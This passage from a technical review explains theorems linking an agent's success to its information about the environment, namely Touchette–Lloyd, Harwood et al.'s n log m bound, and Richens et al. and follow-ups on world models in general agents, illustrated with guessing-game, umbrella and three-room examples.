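The theorem would be false if it compared a sighted policy with the best blind policy on the same inputs, though that comparison would seem more natural. In the harsher game, with the 16 strings that end in 1, a blind player is nearly always wrong. The best they can do is enter a string that never matches, which leaves 31 equally likely outputs and raises the entropy from 4 bits to about 4.95. With this baseline, the theorem would imply that a player who cuts the entropy to 0 needs at least 4.95 bits of information, but the player has only 4 bits, which is all the information available.

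The comparison fails because a sighted policy takes each action in only some of the states in the distribution. In this example, the player enters a given string only when the computer has picked that string. A blind player who faced only that string could enter it every time and keep the entropy at 0. The first step of the proof holds only if B includes such cases.

This is easy to miss in brief statements of the result. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), for instance, describes the baseline only as the largest decrease in entropy that open-loop control can achieve. Dovetail's researchers say they took a long time to appreciate it. It also limits what the theorem can detect, because a blind policy that does extremely well on some unusual inputs raises the baseline for all the others.

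### Information without success, and success without a model

The theorem doesn't hold in reverse, since a policy can have plenty of information about the environment without reducing entropy. In the original guessing game, a player who sees the whole string and enters its opposite, such as 10011 for 01100, has 5 bits of mutual information with the environment. But the guess never matches, so the entropy stays at 5 bits, and a player who can't see the string and always enters 11111 does slightly better. Information also doesn't help when the policy's actions have no effect on the environment.

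Touchette and Lloyd give a less contrived example, a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to the error it measures. Suppose the error and the sensor's noise both follow bell curves of equal width. The reading then contains half a bit of information about the error. A controller that subtracts the whole reading replaces the original error with an equally large one from the noise, so the entropy stays the same. A controller that subtracts half the reading removes half a bit of entropy, the most its information allows. Both controllers have the same mutual information with the error, and they differ only in how well their responses suit the system.

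Richard Kennaway objects that the Good Regulator Theorem's diagram leaves out devices, such as proportional controllers, that sense the variable they control. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem can describe one step of such a device, with X as the controlled variable before the correction and Y as the same variable afterwards. If a temperature error may lie anywhere in an 8°C range and the sensor reports which 1°C band it is in, the reading contains 3 bits. Subtracting the middle of the band leaves an error within a 1°C range, which reduces the entropy by 3 bits. Kennaway's point about models still holds, because this controller needs only a reading and a subtraction, which few people would call a world model.

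Dovetail thinks mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. It is also a behavioural quantity. I(X;A) depends only on how often each action follows each state, so the player who sees four bits could produce it with a 16-row lookup table. The theorem shows that information about the state must reach the action, which rules out any mechanism that cannot sense its environment, but it doesn't show how the mechanism processes that information.

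Mutual information with the state also does not show that a policy reflects the dynamics. The player who enters the opposite string knows the state perfectly but responds as if the game had different rules. Dovetail suggests looking for a similar theorem for information about the dynamics. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) approach this question in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* by asking what an optimal policy reveals about its environment.

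### From low entropy to a chosen goal

One of the three other extensions Dovetail proposed concerns environments in which a policy must remember earlier states to act well. Touchette and Lloyd had already suggested a version for processes with memory. In their version, the controller's past actions are treated as known at every step, and only the information the controller has newly gathered is counted.

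Another would replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A reader sketched a counterexample to the simplest version but did not work out every detail. In it, the environment turns one special combination of state and action into a very simple string and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. If the special state and action share some information, a policy with no information about the state can never produce the combination, so the blind baseline is 0. The combination can then reduce complexity by more than the information its state and action share.

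The remaining proposal is to use expected utility, but the baseline causes a more basic problem. Expected utility is an average over combinations of state and action, so no policy can gain more than the single best combination gives. A blind policy can achieve that gain if the starting distribution always supplies the right state. A sighted policy therefore never exceeds the blind maximum, so the inequality can never show that the policy has any information. Using entropy avoids this problem because a distribution with only one possible state has no entropy to remove.

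In 2026 a Dovetail research fellow found a way to include goals without this baseline. Low entropy is often the wrong target. A poker player, for example, should sometimes raise and sometimes fold with the same hand, because a player who always makes the same move with it is easy to exploit. The fellow's theorem instead specifies a goal distribution over outcomes and measures how far the policy's results are from it using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. If the goal is to succeed every time, the divergence is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of success. The theorem's baseline is the best a blind policy can do on the actual distribution of states.

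The proof for a policy that meets its goal perfectly uses a blurred copy of the policy, which takes each action as often overall as the original does but ignores the state. The average divergence between the two policies' actions is I(X;A), and the divergence between their outcomes cannot be larger. Since the original meets the goal, the blurred copy misses it by at most I(X;A). The best blind policy does at least as well as the blurred copy, so the original's information about the state, I(X;A), must be at least the distance by which the best blind policy misses the goal.

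In the fellow's umbrella example, an agent has to go out for an errand, and it can take an umbrella, leave the umbrella behind or stay at home. It succeeds only if it goes out suitably equipped for the weather. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% and the agent succeeds 99% of the time. The entropy of the outcome is about 0.08 bits, so the agent has removed 0.92 bits. But a blind agent that always stays at home is certain to fail, which removes a full bit. Because the original theorem's baseline includes this policy, which lowers entropy by never going out, the theorem implies nothing about the successful agent's information, even though a 99% success rate looks like good evidence that the agent knows something about the weather.

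Under the new measure, staying at home is the worst possible policy. The best blind agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella and misses the goal by 1 bit, while the successful agent misses it by only about 0.01. The successful agent can have slightly less information about the weather than this difference of 0.99 bits. If its mistakes all come from misjudging the weather, equally often in rain and in sunshine, it has only about 0.92 bits. The general theorem therefore includes a correction for imperfect policies, but it still implies that the agent must have some information about the weather.

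## How much does an optimal policy reveal about its environment?

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem and its extensions concern information about the environment's current state. A separate question is how much a policy reveals about the environment's dynamics, meaning how actions change the state.

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an observer learns about an environment's dynamics from finding out which policy is optimal. In an environment with n states and m actions, the observer learns exactly n log₂ m bits, for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state. The paper first appeared in February 2026 under a different title, and the version cited here is the July revision.

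The environment is a controlled Markov process, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. For example, an environment could have three rooms with two buttons, A and B, in each. Pressing a button moves the agent to one of the three rooms (possibly the same one), and each button in each room has its own probabilities. Two numbers specify each button's probabilities, because the three must sum to 1, so the six buttons need 12 numbers. In general, an environment with n states and m actions has nm(n − 1) free parameters. The observer starts with a uniform distribution over all possible environments, which represents complete ignorance of the dynamics.

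The policies are deterministic and have no memory, so each policy assigns one button to each room. There are 2³ = 8 policies here, and mⁿ in general.

### Why the answer is n log m

The proof first shows that every policy is optimal in the same share of possible environments. In any environment where always pressing A is optimal, swapping the effects of the two buttons in room 1 makes it optimal to press B there and A elsewhere. This is because that policy now moves between the rooms exactly as the all-A policy did before the swap, and every other policy also has a counterpart that moves as it used to.

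The exchange only rearranges the list of transition probabilities, and doing it twice restores the original environment. It therefore pairs each environment where one policy is optimal with one where the other is, so the two sets of environments have the same volume. The same argument works for any two policies, as long as a policy affects the total reward only through the probabilities of moving between states.

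This would not be enough if many environments had several optimal policies. To rule that out, Harwood and colleagues look at the difference between two policies' total rewards as a function of the transition probabilities. This function is real analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line has no area. So if two policies perform differently in even one environment, they tie only on a set of environments with no volume. Two different policies must press different buttons in at least one room. If the button one of them presses there leads straight to the room with the highest reward, and every other button in the building leads to a room at random, that policy collects more reward.

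Apart from a set of environments with zero volume, then, the environment determines the optimal policy, and all mⁿ policies are equally likely to be the optimal one. The mutual information is therefore the whole entropy of the optimal policy:

log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m.

For the three rooms this is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If room 3 has a high reward, the other two have equal low ones, and the agent cares only about its next move, the 3 bits specify which button in each room is more likely to lead to room 3.

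Three bits is not much information about 12 numbers. It cuts the volume of possible environments to an eighth but doesn't fix any of the probabilities. The observer learns that A is better than B in room 1, but not whether A works 90% or 20% of the time. The gap between bits and parameters widens in larger environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy provides roughly 46 bits of information about 1,900 free parameters.

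### Three ways of adding up reward

The theorem covers the three usual ways of adding up reward over time: a total over a fixed number of steps, an infinite sum that discounts later rewards, and a long-run average. The swapping argument is the same for all three, and only the proof of analyticity differs. The fixed-length total is a polynomial in the transition probabilities. The discounted sum is a geometric series of matrices, which equals a ratio of polynomials. The long-run average depends on how often the agent visits each state, which is also a ratio of polynomials as long as no transition probability is zero. Environments with a zero transition probability have no volume, so the proof can leave them out.

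The one exception is when the agent is rewarded for a single step, in which case every state must be a possible starting point. If the agent always starts in room 1, the buttons it would press in rooms 2 and 3 don't affect its reward. If it chooses those buttons arbitrarily, its policy provides 1 bit instead of 3. This requirement doesn't apply with two or more steps, because in almost every environment the first step can lead to any room.

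For a fixed number of steps, "optimal" means only the best of the mⁿ policies without memory. An agent that could count the steps left might do better by working towards a distant reward early on and taking whichever reward is nearest at the end.

### What the bits do and don't measure

A one-step maximizer that can start in any room provides 3 bits about the three-room environment, and so does an agent that maximizes its reward over a thousand steps. The number of bits therefore cannot be used to tell whether an agent plans. Harwood and colleagues prove in an appendix that n log₂ m is also an upper limit. Whatever the observer believed beforehand, learning which of eight policies is optimal provides at most 3 bits on average. The one-step maximizer already provides that much, so planning cannot add more.

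The number of bits does not depend on success at any particular goal either. The worst possible policy for one reward is the best policy for the opposite reward, so an agent that always does as badly as it can also provides 3 bits.

The theorem is about the relation between environments and their optimal policies, so it applies to a training process that finds the optimal policy in whatever environment it runs, not to a single policy that happens to suit its environment. Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot that presses A in every room of every building. This policy is optimal in an eighth of possible buildings, so someone who learns that it is optimal in their own building gains 3 bits of information about the building. But the policy is the same in every building, so it has no mutual information with the building.

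Harwood and colleagues say explicitly that their result concerns an amount of information, not the form of an internal model. They still call n log₂ m a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that an optimal agent needs. That is a generous use of the term, because a three-entry table such as A, B, A holds all 3 bits, but nobody could use it to predict where a button leads.

Two agents with different rewards can have the same number of bits of information about an environment but know different things about it. This fits Harwood's 2024 argument in *Abstractions are not Natural* that different minds use the same concepts almost entirely because the minds are similar (in their senses, limits and goals), not because there is a natural way to divide up the world. In Harwood's example, a program rewarded for blackening the top half of a grid of pixels would need the concept "top half", while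 one rewarded for blackening the centre would need "middle square". A defender of natural abstractions replied that such narrow programs aren't a fair test, because the hypothesis predicts convergence among highly capable, general systems, for which other ways of reasoning would be wrong or need far too many resources.

The result also depends on the uniform starting distribution, although the theorem holds for any other distribution that treats the actions alike. Observers often know beforehand what real actions tend to do. If the observer already thinks, separately for each room, that A has a 90% chance of being the better button, learning the optimal policy provides only about 1.4 bits. The uniform distribution also gives zero probability to environments without randomness, such as a chess board or a maze, where actions are often equally good. If each button always leads to one fixed room,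 chosen at random from the three, then a third of the time both buttons in a room lead to the same place and the choice between them reveals nothing.

### Recovering the whole environment from many goals

A stronger conclusion requires assuming more about the agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must have learned the environment's transition probabilities, since anyone can extract them from its policy. They are replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations because the world is its own best model.

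Their environment is also a controlled Markov process. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent is deterministic and sees the state exactly. Unlike Harwood's agent, it receives a goal as an input and may use its whole history. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach room 2, then press A, then land in room 3", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth d, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

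The proof estimates the probability p that pressing A in room 2 leads to room 3 by giving the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press A as its first action and then, over 20 trials of button A in room 2, land in room 3 at most k times. Or it can press B first and then land in room 3 more than k times. An optimal agent's first action shows which outcome it is more likely to achieve. The test is repeated for each k from 0 to 20. If p is 0.35, an optimal agent presses B first for every k up to 6 and A first from k = 7. The value of k at which it switches is close to the expected number of times it lands in room 3, 20 × 0.35 = 7, so dividing that value by 20 gives an estimate of p.

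More trials give a better estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each trial uses two sub-goals and the opening bet uses one, so 20 trials make a goal of depth 41. For an optimal agent and p = 0.35, this guarantees an error of at most about 0.11. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take about 4,550 sub-goals. But for any δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, so even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information if its success rate doesn't drop on very long goals.

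Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not have a world model. They construct one whose policy is compatible with any value of a transition probability between 0 and 1. This is consistent with Harwood's finding that a one-step maximizer provides as many bits as any other, because a policy can provide information about a probability without ruling out any of its values. Take an environment with two states, only one of them rewarding, and two actions, A and B. Before the observer sees the policy, their best estimate of each action's chance of reaching the rewarding state is 1/2. If a one-step maximizer chooses A, the estimates become 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, though either probability could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

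Harwood mainly objects that the agent must be good at a whole class of goals, and that these goals feel unnatural. Harwood and colleagues point out that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Their own theorem requires only one goal, which is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.

The criticism is fair as far as the proof goes. A graded series of bets on how often one button leads to one room is close to a direct test of the value of p, so it isn't surprising that the answers reveal it. But choices between two routes to success are common in ordinary tasks. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer, depending on which is more likely to work. They also note that the proof uses only a small subset of the goals,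 and they think many other sets of tasks would work too.

Their experiments suggest that the method works under weaker conditions than the theorem requires. They trained agents on random trajectories through an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the depth of the goals the agent could handle.

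The theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Random policies and hidden states

Real agents often act at random and rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), written at Dovetail, extends the theorem to both cases. For random policies, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin on every bet would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that threshold, the error still shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, though the guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent.

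The extension to partial observation applies even to an agent whose sensors give the same blank reading in every room. The theorem still implies that such an agent, if it is good enough, has information about the transition probabilities, because the goals refer to the actual rooms. The agent needs to know p to make its opening bet well, and no later decision matters. Since there is no deadline, it can then press buttons at random until enough trials have taken place, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent with blank readings could be optimal without knowing anything about the rooms. A time penalty might also make the result false.

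Cifuentes also answers part of Harwood's complaint about the goals by showing that much simpler ones are enough for deterministic agents. Each goal offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the chance of success, p, is 0.35, an optimal agent prefers betting on two failures in a row (a chance of about 0.42) to betting on one success, but prefers one success to three failures in a row (about 0.27). Those two choices place p between about 0.32 and 0.38. As the runs get longer, the error falls faster than in the original theorem.

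Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement that the agent do well on every goal with a limit on its average shortfall, which is closer to what the experiments tested. Under this weaker premise, deeper goals no longer shrink the guaranteed error bound toward zero. If the average shortfall is 5%, the bound never falls below 0.05. For partial observation, Nayebi draws a conclusion about memory instead of trying to recover the hidden dynamics. If two histories call for clearly different bets about what will happen next, an agent that bets well must remember them differently. In a corridor of identical doors, for example, an agent that reliably predicts what is behind the next one must keep some record of how many it has passed. This applies only to differences that the goals test.

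The n log₂ m theorem doesn't yet have extensions like these. It assumes that the policy is deterministic, has no memory and sees the state exactly, and that the reward depends only on the state. It also requires the policy to be exactly optimal, which is probably the most serious restriction, since trained systems are rarely optimal. Harwood and colleagues list all of these as problems for future work, and ask whether a policy within δ of the best performance must still provide some minimum amount of information about the environment.

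In simple cases the information declines gradually. In the environment with two states and two actions, suppose a one-step agent tosses a coin whenever the two actions' chances of reaching the rewarding state are within 10 percentage points of each other. This happens in 19% of cases, so the agent's choice provides 0.81 bits per state instead of 1. If the agent ignores differences of up to 50 points, its choice provides only 0.25 bits. A general theorem would have to give the minimum information for any number of states and any reward, including long-run rewards, where a small loss in one state can affect the value of every other state.
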